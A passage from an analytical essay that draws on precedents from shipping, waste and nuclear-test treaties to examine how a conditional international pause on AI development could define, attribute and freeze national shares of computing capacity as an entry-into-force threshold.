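IMO declared the conditions met the same day, using world fleet figures that were six days old, and the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025. The floating method caused no apparent trouble here. The parties' tonnage was almost six percentage points above the threshold and their recycling capacity was about a tenth above the requirement, so errors like those of 2015 would not have changed the result. The states also had fourteen years to get used to the formula.

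### Cargo figures as a condition of joining

The 2010 protocol on hazardous and noxious substances sets up a fund to compensate people harmed by spills of chemicals and other dangerous cargo. The companies that receive such cargo pay into the fund, so the protocol's threshold depends on how much of this cargo arrives in each country. Commercial fleet data would not have been enough to tell whether the threshold was met.

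States had been slow to supply the figures under the earlier, 1996 version of the treaty. An overview on the HNS Convention website (2018) describes the missing reports as "a serious obstacle". IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010) therefore made the data a condition of ratification. A state must submit its cargo totals for the previous calendar year when it joins, and the Secretary-General must refuse a ratification that arrives without them. The state must then report again by 31 May each year until the protocol takes effect. If it fails to do so, it is suspended as a contracting state until it sends the missing figures.

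The protocol enters into force eighteen months after two conditions are met. At least 12 states must have joined, including four with at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each. In the preceding calendar year, companies in the member states must also have received a total of at least 40 million tonnes of cargo that counts towards the fund's general account. The general account excludes oil and liquefied gas, which have their own accounts.

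The threshold of 40 million tonnes is an absolute amount rather than a share of a changing total, so growth in other countries does not affect whether the members meet it. The count still depends on the members' current imports, which can fall.

Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined the protocol on 14 April 2026, bringing the number of parties to 12. IMO's *Ratification by Germany, acceptance by the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026) recorded 27.8 million tonnes of relevant cargo for the four in 2025. Once the eight earlier parties had completed their reports for the same year, IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) announced a total of 49,484,117 tonnes and gave 29 May as the date the requirements were met. The protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027. Finland became the thirteenth party on 30 June 2026, according to the status page of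 the HNS Convention (2026).

The count took a little over six weeks, and the total was nearly a quarter above the threshold, but the result depended on more states than that margin suggests. Without the Netherlands the total would have been 38.0 million tonnes, and without Belgium 39.8 million, both below the threshold. Slovakia reported no relevant cargo but still counted as one of exactly 12 parties. If any party had missed the deadline and been suspended, there would presumably have been only 11 until it reported or Finland joined. Requiring states to file data when they ratify prevents gaps in the count, but it also lets a member delay the count by failing to send a form.

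Current figures can still be inaccurate. IOPC Funds (2023), the organisation preparing the new fund, reminded governments that states need to report only totals before the protocol takes effect, with detailed reports and lists of companies to follow. Belgium's entry for liquefied petroleum gas rose from zero in April to about 2.66 million tonnes in the table that IMO issued on 1 June. The change did not affect the result because this gas does not count towards the 40 million tonnes, but a similar change in Belgium's general cargo could have been decisive.

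The companies that will pay have a reason to keep the reported amounts low, because their contributions depend on how much cargo they receive. A government that wants the treaty to start soon has a reason to want them high. Once the conditions are met, later figures do not affect entry into force, because the protocol starts the eighteen months on that date and does not require another check at the end. A fall in imports during 2026 should therefore not delay the protocol.

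### Three-fourths of which parties?

The denominator can also change when a threshold counts states. The Basel Convention regulates international trade in hazardous waste. Its parties adopted the Ban Amendment in September 1995 to stop rich countries, mainly members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from exporting such waste to poorer ones. Under Article 17(5) of the convention, the amendment needed ratification by three-fourths of "the Parties who accepted" it.

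The wording is awkward because "acceptance" often means ratification in treaty law, and any number of ratifications would meet a threshold of three-fourths of the states that had ratified. The parties therefore had to read the clause as referring to some other group, and two readings emerged.

Under the fixed-time reading, the denominator was the 87 countries that were parties when the amendment was adopted, so 66 of them had to ratify. Under the current-time reading, the denominator was the number of parties at the time of each new ratification, which grew as more countries joined the convention.

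In 2004 the convention's secretariat asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which advises on the UN Secretary-General's work as depositary, how to count. In replies excerpted on the Basel Convention website, the office wrote that neither the clause nor its negotiating history settled the matter, and that the Secretary-General's practice was to use the current number of parties wherever a treaty was silent or ambiguous. The convention then had 159 parties, so the amendment needed 120 ratifications, and the depositary would have to recalculate that number whenever another state joined.

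In a letter of February 2007, the office described the depositary's position as subsidiary, applying only when the parties had not clearly indicated what they wanted. If the parties formally agreed on another interpretation, the depositary would follow it.

Supporters of the ban wanted the lower number. In *Intervention BAN Amendment*, a statement to the parties' ninth conference, a campaigner argued that the plain text supported the fixed-time reading and that the parties had mentioned only that reading for years. The campaigner also appealed to the majority's wish to bring the ban into force as soon as possible. That wish was a good reason for the parties to choose the fixed-time reading, but weak evidence of what the drafters had meant.

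Between 1995 and 2004 the number of parties rose by 72, which raised the current-time requirement by 54 ratifications. The new parties could make the threshold easier to reach only if more than three-quarters of them ratified the amendment. Those that joined the convention but ignored the amendment made it harder for the ban to take effect, even if they had not opposed it.

The parties settled the question at their tenth conference in 2011. Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a tally kept by a campaign group, says they chose the fixed-time approach, so 66 of the original 87 had to ratify. At the time of that tally, 51 had done so. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law* (2019) reported that the amendment became law in December 2019 as Article 4A of the convention. This was 24 years after its adoption.

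The 2011 decision gave supporters a fixed threshold, but they still had to persuade countries that were parties in 1995. Ratifications by countries that joined the convention later no longer counted towards the threshold, and any 22 of the original 87 parties could block the amendment by not ratifying. Under the current-time reading, later joiners' ratifications would also have counted, and with 159 parties, it would have taken 40 holdouts to block the amendment.

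## What a compute baseline would have to define

The shipping treaties could use current figures because governments already agreed how to measure a ship and which state it belonged to. AI chips have no settled equivalent of gross tonnage, and they aren't registered to a state as ships are. Negotiators of a conditional pause would have to define the unit of compute and who counts as its holder before they could usefully argue about freezing each participant's weight in the count.

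### Which chips count, and for how much

A party's installed capacity is the computing its chips could deliver at full speed, while its capacity in use is what they actually deliver, which varies with customers' demand and the power supply. A party could lower its capacity in use by running its chips less in the month of the count. Installed capacity is also a better measure of the danger, since a party can use idle chips in a prohibited training run the next day.

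The treaty would still have to specify when a chip becomes installed, because chips can wait months for a building or a power connection. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls chip exports, required companies to report chips they had transferred but not yet installed. Under MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, chips in the same place form a cluster, so a crate of seventeen H100s would apparently count even before the chips were installed.

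MIRI defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, plus any other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for it, which might include gaming graphics cards. It leaves the precise list to an annex. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyses enforcement only for AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

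BIS avoided some of this by counting only chips above a set level of performance. A cut-off is easy to apply, but it can badly understate a party's capacity. If the cut-off were a third of an H100, a party with 100,000 chips just below it would have no weight, even though those chips together would nearly match 33,000 H100s. This could easily happen, because Nvidia has designed slower chips for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

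The next choice is the unit. Besides its 16-bit speed, MIRI gives the H100-equivalent a second definition, a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second are 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, and its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher just by doing less precise arithmetic. A chip that is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers has the same TPP with both.

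MIRI's two definitions agree for the H100 but can disagree for other chips. Suppose a newer chip matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and is eight times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running finished models. Its TPP is 15,840 in 16-bit arithmetic and 31,680 in 4-bit. American export rules use the highest figure, while MIRI's formula doesn't specify a format.

| Holder | Chips | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | Highest TPP | H100-equivalents by highest TPP |
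|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 24 H100s | 23,760 | 24 | 380,160 | 24 |
| Second company | 15 newer chips | 14,850 | 15 | 475,200 | 30 |

The first company is 60% larger on one unit, and the second is 25% larger on the other. The choice of unit also affects whether the second company would be monitored. MIRI's monitoring limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. The second company is below that limit by 16-bit speed but well above it by highest TPP. Neither unit measures a chip's memory or the speed of its links to other chips, both of which affect how much of its peak speed a large training run can use.

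The 16-chip limit works better for inspections than it would for a baseline. One of MIRI's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and aren't covered, so a country with a thousand separate pairs could have 16,000 H100s that the baseline wouldn't count. A compute threshold would also need the figures before the treaty enters into force, but the draft gives parties 120 days after that to complete their inventory.

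A chip's peak speed is a design figure that doesn't fall with age. An H100 from 2023 keeps its TPP of 15,840 until someone takes the chip off the list. BIS's guidelines required companies to report chips they had lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale, and such reports are accurate if owners keep good records. A standard discount for age would be simpler, but it could change which party ranks higher. If the treaty assumed that a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a party with 100,000 three-year-old H100s would have 72,900 left, fewer than a party with 80,000 new ones. Any discount should follow failure rates rather than accounting values, since a written-off chip can still train a model.

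### One data centre and three states

An attribution rule assigns each chip to one participant. The states where a chip is owned, located and used often differ. Suppose a data centre in a host state holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cloud company based in a second state owns the chips, and an AI laboratory based in a third state rents all of them. The world total is one million H100-equivalents. Apart from this data centre, the host state has 50,000, the owner's state 360,000, the laboratory's state 150,000, and all other states combined 340,000.

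| Attribution rule | Host state | Owner's state | Laboratory's state | Total without the owner's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15% | 36% | 15% | 64% |
| Ownership | 5% | 46% | 15% | 54% |
| Control, meaning the renter | 5% | 36% | 25% | 64% |

With a 55% threshold, the pause could not start without the owner's state under the ownership rule, but it could under either of the other rules.

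Control is the hardest of the three to define. The laboratory decides what to run, but the owner can end the lease and the host government can cut the power. BIS recognised in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips and have access to them. It asked the owner of the chips to apply for authorisation.

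If renting compute counts as controlling it, participants' weights also change with every contract. A regulator can ask who the renters are. For certain advanced chips, BIS (2026) requires export licence applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. But such a list can be out of date as soon as a laboratory switches cloud providers.

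One useful test for assigning chips to a state is whether its ratification would take them out of use. The host state can inspect and close the site even if the owner objects. The owner's state can order the company to stop, although it has to act across a border. If only the state of the laboratory renting the chips joins, the laboratory stops, but the owner can rent the same chips to someone else. Counting by renter would therefore credit a party with capacity that its ratification doesn't remove.

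MIRI's draft mostly fits the location rule, because each party must declare the clusters within its jurisdiction and open them to monitoring. But the draft's ban on large training runs applies to any entity within a party's jurisdiction, so it could also cover a laboratory that rents chips abroad.

However, the available data make it easier to count chips by owner than by location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. It has traced only 15% to the facilities that house them, though it was looking only for large sites and a determined effort could locate more.

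### Registered and owned tonnage

Shipping states had a similar argument in 1959, at the first assembly of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the IMO. Its convention reserved at least eight of the Maritime Safety Committee's fourteen seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". The phrase could mean the nations with the most tonnage under their flags or those whose citizens owned the most. The choice decided whether Liberia and Panama, where many foreign owners registered their ships, would have seats.

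The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) records how the organization's assembly elected the committee. A list taken from Lloyd's Register, the standard catalogue of merchant ships, ranked Liberia third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage. The assembly voted on the countries one at a time, rejecting Liberia 14 to 11 and Panama 14 to 9, and electing the countries ranked ninth and tenth. It then asked the Court whether it had constituted the committee lawfully.

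Britain argued that ships really had to belong to the countries in question, and that Liberia and Panama could contribute little to maritime safety. The Netherlands added that registered tonnage might be no measure of a country's actual importance as a ship-owning nation. Both governments denied that the phrase had a precise technical meaning. In their view, the convention required committee members to have "an important interest in maritime safety" and let the assembly judge which countries qualified.

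Norway proposed a formula that would have taken the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracted the tonnage that foreigners owned, and added the tonnage that the country's nationals had registered elsewhere. This rule could at least produce a number, unlike the appeal to the assembly's judgement.

Liberia and Panama answered that the assembly had no choice to make, because the convention reserved seats for *the* largest ship-owning nations and Lloyd's Register showed which nations those were. The United States representative agreed, saying that the assembly could not exclude two countries that together had 15% of the world's active fleet.

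The Court advised on 8 June 1960, by nine votes to five, that the assembly had not formed the committee as the convention required. It reasoned that if the assembly could decide for itself who counted as a large ship-owning nation, the guarantee of eight seats would mean nothing. The Court held that an objective measure was necessary, and that only registered tonnage and tonnage beneficially owned by a country's nationals deserved serious consideration.

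The Court chose registered tonnage partly because the organisation already relied on it. The assembly had used it to divide the organisation's costs, so countries with large registered fleets paid more. The convention's entry-into-force clause required 21 states to join, including seven with at least a million gross tons each. When the parties met that condition in 1958, nobody asked who owned the ships. The French and Spanish texts used the same verb for having tonnage in that clause as in the clause on committee seats. The Court described the entry condition as "an automatic criterion" for deciding when the convention came into force.

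The Court also thought that shareholders' nationalities would be "difficult to catalogue, to ascertain and to measure". Britain had called that test unnecessarily complicated during the assembly's debate, and the Court quoted the remark in support of its conclusion. Finally, the committee's safety recommendations would need cooperation from the states with jurisdiction over much of the world's tonnage, which were the states of registration.

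President Klaestad dissented. He read the article as setting two separate conditions, so a country with one of the largest fleets still had to show an important interest in maritime safety. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it would have left the assembly without a number for judging whether a country had that interest.

Registration was easy to count and tied each ship to the state with legal authority over it. For chips, the host state has the most direct authority, but the owner is usually easier to identify. The Court's objection to tracing ownership is also weaker for chips, because a treaty could assign them by where the owning company has its headquarters and ignore its shareholders.

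### The American diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule that counted chips both by country and by company headquarters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. According to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), companies in 18 partner countries could buy chips fairly freely, while roughly two dozen places, including China, remained almost shut out. About 150 countries in between faced limits.

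According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the quota equals about 49,874 H100s, close to the 50,000 advanced chips given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its quota by signing a security arrangement with the United States.

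Large companies could apply to become validated end users, which gave them easier access to chips if they met security requirements. BIS counted an ordinary company's licensed chips against the host country's quota. It counted a validated company's chips against a separate allowance for that company instead, so two identical shipments to the same city could count against different limits.

The allowance for a validated company from the United States or a partner country depended on both who owned the chips and where they were. BIS added up the TPP of all advanced chips owned by the company, its subsidiaries and its parents. The company could place at most 25% of that total outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

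Suppose three American companies each owned a million H100-equivalents. Each could install up to 70,000 in the same middle-group country, which could also import 50,000 under its own quota. The country could then host 260,000, but only 50,000 of them would count toward the quota. BIS designed the export control this way to reward companies that accepted its security terms, but anyone who used the quota figures as national weights would miss about four-fifths of the chips.

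BIS included subsidiaries and parents, citing credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. But a joint venture might then appear in the totals of both its parents. Double counting does little harm when each company has its own limit, whereas in a baseline it would make the world's shares add up to more than 100%. A treaty that counted by headquarters would need a rule for dividing joint ventures.

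On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Brookings had objected that the limits would push other countries towards non-American suppliers, which is an argument against rationing chips, not against how BIS counted them. Companies never had to file the twice-yearly chip reports that the rule required, so its definitions can serve as an example but were never tested in practice.

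Its text was still in the federal regulations in August 2026, although BIS was not enforcing the new requirements. An older restriction based on headquarters remains in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

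### Military and undeclared chips

A government might accept a pause but refuse to list its military data centres. MIRI's draft requires parties to place all covered clusters within their jurisdiction in declared facilities. As worded, this includes military clusters. Counting military data centres would give the most accurate weights, if governments declared them honestly.

Leaving military chips out would make the count easier to agree on, but the treaty would then have to define "military". A defence ministry may own its chips or rent them from a commercial cloud provider that also serves banks. If the definition depended on use, a government could change its weight in the count just by reclassifying a data centre.

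Undeclared chips raise the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch's estimate of 20.2 million chips includes some without an identified company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Suppose a treaty left out all 3.36 million and its parties held exactly 55% of the rest, with every chip counting equally. The parties' real share would be about 46% if outsiders owned all the missing chips, and about 62% if the parties owned them all. These are extreme cases, because some of the owners are known, but they show how much omitted chips can affect whether a threshold is met.

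The third option is to assign a negotiated fixed figure, like the IMF's quotas. The figure could not be a uniform percentage, because adding 5% to every state's civilian capacity would leave each state's share unchanged. Negotiators could instead agree on a separate amount for each military power, but each power might then bargain over its figure with its veto in mind.

A simpler version would add an allowance for hidden chips to the denominator without crediting it to any party. With an allowance of 10% of declared capacity, parties would need 60.5% of the declared total to meet a 55% threshold. This has the same effect as a higher threshold, and governments would not have to say whose hidden chips they had in mind.

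## The case for and against freezing compute weights at signing

Once negotiators have agreed on a unit of compute and a rule for assigning chips to parties, they must choose a date for fixing the weights. The day of signing is the obvious choice because states would know every weight before they committed themselves, and nobody could change the count later by finding chips, building them or moving them across a border. But a party's share of world AI capacity can change a great deal between signing and the last required ratification.

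### What freezing would achieve

The main advantage of freezing compute weights at signing is that states can work out years ahead which combinations of ratifications would start the pause. A fixed table also lets a foreign ministry or a journalist add up the share from a list of ratifications and get the same answer as the depositary, but a table that the parties reissued every January would be just as easy to add up.

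Freezing the weights also stops late data from reopening the count. This prevents a party from changing the count by claiming a self-serving error in its own inventory just before the decisive ratification, but it also blocks honest corrections. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the median is almost 4% of the total. If negotiators had frozen a table that missed those chips, the error would have remained for as long as the table was in use. States would still argue over the data, but they would do so during the negotiation, when a state that disliked its weight could refuse to sign.

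If weights are frozen, a party can't increase its weight by building more chips. If weights were instead updated with current figures, a small party could raise its share by one percentage point by installing about 170,000 more H100-equivalents. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so this would cost several billion dollars. If the world total then tripled in a year, those chips would add only a third of a point to the party's share. Few governments would pay that much for weight alone.

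Under a floating baseline, a state that slowed construction while waiting for others to join would see its weight shrink, and states that kept building would gain more say over when the pause starts. Freezing the weights at signing removes that penalty. It also creates a deadline for installing chips, because chips installed after the signing never add to a state's weight.

Finally, with frozen weights each state knows what its accession adds. Finland's transport ministry couldn't be sure in 2016 that its ratification would bring the ballast water rules into force, whereas Russia knew in 2004 that Kyoto depended on it. But a state that knows it is decisive can ask for something in return. In May 2004 President Putin promised to speed up Kyoto's ratification on the same day that the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Floating weights give a holdout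 some reason to settle early, since growth elsewhere might make its ratification unnecessary.

### How fast compute shares move

None of these advantages requires the weights to stay accurate, and emission shares tend to change slowly anyway, because a country's emissions come largely from power stations, vehicles and buildings that last for decades. The stock of AI chips changes much faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1).

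The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The growth rate also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, world capacity grew 2.6 times in 8-bit arithmetic but 4.6 times in its estimated ability to run AI agents. A Russian trade-press report of the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the higher figure. According to the report, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of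 the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity for agents. A party that had bought mostly Blackwells could therefore gain weight much faster if compute were measured by capacity for agents rather than by arithmetic.

As with the shipping fleets, shares of compute change only when the parties grow at different rates, so fast growth alone does not make a frozen table wrong.

Those differences have been large. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's estimates, puts the American share of new computing power at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The American share of all computing power supplied since 2022 must therefore have been between 60% and 63% at the end of 2024, and it rose roughly ten percentage points in eighteen months, to about 72% by June 2026. By comparison, the first 17 parties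 to the Hong Kong Convention saw their share of world tonnage fall by about one and a quarter percentage points over a slightly longer period.

With a two-thirds threshold and weights frozen at the end of 2024, the United States would have needed a partner with several per cent of world compute capacity. With mid-2026 figures, it would have met the threshold alone, and only a separate minimum number of participants would have prevented a unilateral pause.

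China's weight is much less certain than its trend. Epoch AI puts the weight at about 10% by supply since 2022, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that Epoch AI says had been falling. Epoch AI gave China 15% in May 2025 based on the location of known computing clusters. The highest figure is about three times the lowest, though the figures cover different dates and different chips.

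Uncertainty about smuggling widens the range of estimates for China's share of world compute. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total, which implies some 1.3 million from other sources. If that 1.3 million is right, the low and high smuggling estimates would put China at roughly 9% and 17% of Stanford HAI's world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts as lower bounds because so little information is public. According to Epoch AI, the smuggling estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. A treaty that assigned compute to renters would therefore need another estimate.

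Weights would change even faster in an agreement among companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. It also estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew by nearly half that year. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from cloud companies. Among owners, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

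### Five parties over eighteen months

An invented example shows how such shifts could affect a count. Five parties sign a treaty with a two-thirds threshold and no count condition, and their compute weights freeze that day. All five keep building over the next eighteen months.

| Party | Units at signing | Frozen weight | Units 18 months later | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 150 | 44.1% |
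| B | 20 | 20% | 80 | 23.5% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 20 | 5.9% |
| D | 5 | 5% | 80 | 23.5% |
| E | 5 | 5% | 10 | 2.9% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 340 | 100% |

The total grows by a factor of 3.4, which is modest by recent standards; at Emberson's rate of 3.3 times a year, the factor would have been about six. Party D is unusual because its capacity rises sixteenfold. That would be extraordinary for a country that already had many chips, but D starts with few, which makes fast growth easier, and the increase is close to OpenAI's over two years.

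If A and C ratify, the pause begins because they hold 70% of the frozen weights. But they have only just over half of current capacity, so they commit 170 units while B and D can keep using the other 160. If A and D ratify instead, the pause does not begin because they hold only 65% of the frozen weights, even though they have 67.6% of current capacity, more than A and C.

How much this hurts A depends on when A ratifies. If A is the last to ratify, it can see from the current figures that D has grown, and decline. If A ratifies soon after signing, C can bind it eighteen months later, when A would no longer have agreed. A cautious government would therefore wait until the others had ratified, and the others might do the same. A conditional promise was supposed to make early ratification safe, and this waiting undoes much of that benefit.

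A has good reason to worry about the capacity left outside. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader in AI development and a follower six months behind. The follower normally needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan assumed most of the inputs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts, but the model helps explain why A would care more about D's 80 units now than about the 5 it had at signing.

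Supporters of freezing could answer that D can grow only if somebody sells it chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders both advanced chips and the machines for making them, and that outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. If that worked, the parties' real share would rise after the pause began. But the treaty's export controls would not take effect until the threshold was met, and D did its buying before then. Suppliers that wanted the pause could refuse to sell to D in the meantime, though they would lose some revenue.

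### An earlier date or a second test

Negotiators who fear a rush to build compute before signing could freeze the weights at an earlier date. Suppose they use figures from a year before signing, when A held 20 units, B 12, C 5, D 1 and E 2. The weights are then 50%, 30%, 12.5%, 2.5% and 5%. The table below applies the same two-thirds threshold to the two frozen baselines and to current data.

| Who joins | Frozen a year before signing | Frozen at signing | Current data |
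|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80.0% – yes | 80.0% – yes | 67.6% – yes |
| A and C | 62.5% – no | 70.0% – yes | 50.0% – no |
| A and D | 52.5% – no | 65.0% – no | 67.6% – yes |
| A, C and E | 67.5% – yes | 75.0% – yes | 52.9% – no |
| A, D and E | 57.5% – no | 70.0% – yes | 70.6% – yes |
| Everyone except A | 50.0% – no | 40.0% – no | 55.9% – no |

The earlier date takes away what A gained by tripling its capacity during the negotiations. This happens to bring A's weight closer to its later share of 44.1%. But D gets a weight of only 2.5% although it holds 23.5% of current capacity, and A, D and E together fall short although they hold more than 70%. A party that started late has the most to lose from an early baseline and might refuse to sign.

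An earlier baseline date would be hard to cheat on only if good records existed for it. States could not build chips retroactively, but they could dispute how many they had. Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips have weaker coverage before 2023 and include Google's chips only from that year.

The third design freezes the weights at signing but also requires the ratifying parties to hold two-thirds of current capacity. A and C would pass the frozen test but fail the current one, so A could ratify early without the risk that C's ratification would bind it to a pause covering only half the world's compute. A and D would still fail, because a coalition with enough current capacity must also pass the frozen test.

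Requiring both tests also brings back the disputes that freezing was meant to prevent, and lets an outsider block the pause by building more compute. A and B together hold 230 of 340 units, or 67.6%, which is just enough to meet the threshold. If D, which has not ratified, adds six units to its 80, an increase of less than a tenth, the world total rises to 346 and the share held by A and B falls to 66.5%, which blocks the pause. B could respond only by building more chips itself.

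A lower second threshold makes this much harder. At 60% of current capacity, D would need more than 43 extra units to stop A and B, over half as much again as it already has. A and C would still fall short, even with E. The lower threshold also leaves more room for errors in the current data, which matters because estimates for China, a major power, differ widely.

The parties could instead replace the frozen table on a fixed date. A and D would pass once the new table took effect. But D would gain 18 percentage points by waiting for it, and every party would again have a reason to build before that date. GATT's parties replaced their trade figures in a similar way, but over years in which a country's share of world trade was unlikely to rise almost fivefold.

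A has a veto under all three main designs. At a two-thirds threshold, any party with more than a third of the weight can block a decision, and A has 60% at signing, 50% a year earlier and 44.1% on current data. The designs differ in how the veto could end. If only current data counted, A would lose its veto once the others held 300 units against its 150. Under a table frozen at signing, the others stay at 40% however much they build. Adding the second test wouldn't remove the veto, because the parties would still have to pass the frozen one.

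A frozen table protects a leader whose share of compute is falling. But the American share has been rising, so freezing now would limit the weight of the country that is furthest ahead. With more than 60% at any recent date, the United States could block a two-thirds threshold whether or not the weights were frozen. China, with about 10%, could block the pause alone only if the threshold were above 90%, and then any group of small states with a tenth of the world's compute could block it too. If the purpose is to reassure Washington that China will stop too, neither a frozen nor a current table can do that at a threshold the parties are likely to meet. Negotiators might then prefer to name the countries that must join.

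### The test-ban treaty's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, shows the danger of a fixed baseline without weights. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Those states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the text, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. Colombia, which had a small research reactor, had the same power to block the treaty as the United States, and did not ratify it until 2008.

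More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The drafters could foresee part of this. India had already said it would not sign, and objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on India. Britain, China and Russia wanted India on the list anyway, because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998.

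Whether weights would have avoided the deadlock depends on what the drafters had weighed. They could, for example, have counted operating power reactors. At the end of 1995 the United States had about 109 of the world's 437, or 25%, while China, India and Pakistan together had 14. By 2001 the states that had ratified had roughly 70% of those reactors. If the treaty had required ratification by states with two-thirds of them, it would probably have entered into force within about five years. Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea had no operating power reactors, so they would have had no weight and could not have delayed it.

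But that treaty would have bound mostly states that had no plans to test, and left the United States, China, India and Pakistan free to do so. The governments that insisted on India's participation might well have rejected it. If the drafters had weighted states by their nuclear warheads instead, the outcome would have depended almost entirely on the United States and Russia, which had well over nine-tenths of them. Weights would have removed the small states' vetoes, but a ban that included every nuclear power would still have needed the consent of each one.

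If a conditional pause named only the United States and China, there would be two vetoes instead of 44, and a weight condition could cover everyone else. But it would be hard to keep the list that short. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also wants Taiwan and the Netherlands to take part because they control crucial steps in making chips, which a count of installed capacity wouldn't reflect. Each added country would protect the others from one more possible defector but give one more government the power to prevent the pause.

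The test-ban treaty also offers no way to correct the list before it enters into force, because parties can propose amendments only after that. Until then, the states that have ratified can do little more than meet every two years and urge the rest to ratify. A compute treaty with frozen weights would have the same weakness unless its text set a date for replacing the table and said who could replace it before the treaty entered into force.

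## Agreeing the first numbers

Negotiators can fix compute weights at signing only if they already have the figures, and under the published drafts the figures come too late. MIRI's draft gives parties 120 days after entry into force to register their chip clusters. This is harmless while the draft has no weight condition for entry into force. If a drafter added one and took the weights from the registers, the treaty could never take effect, because it would need the weights first and no state would have to register its clusters until the treaty was in force.

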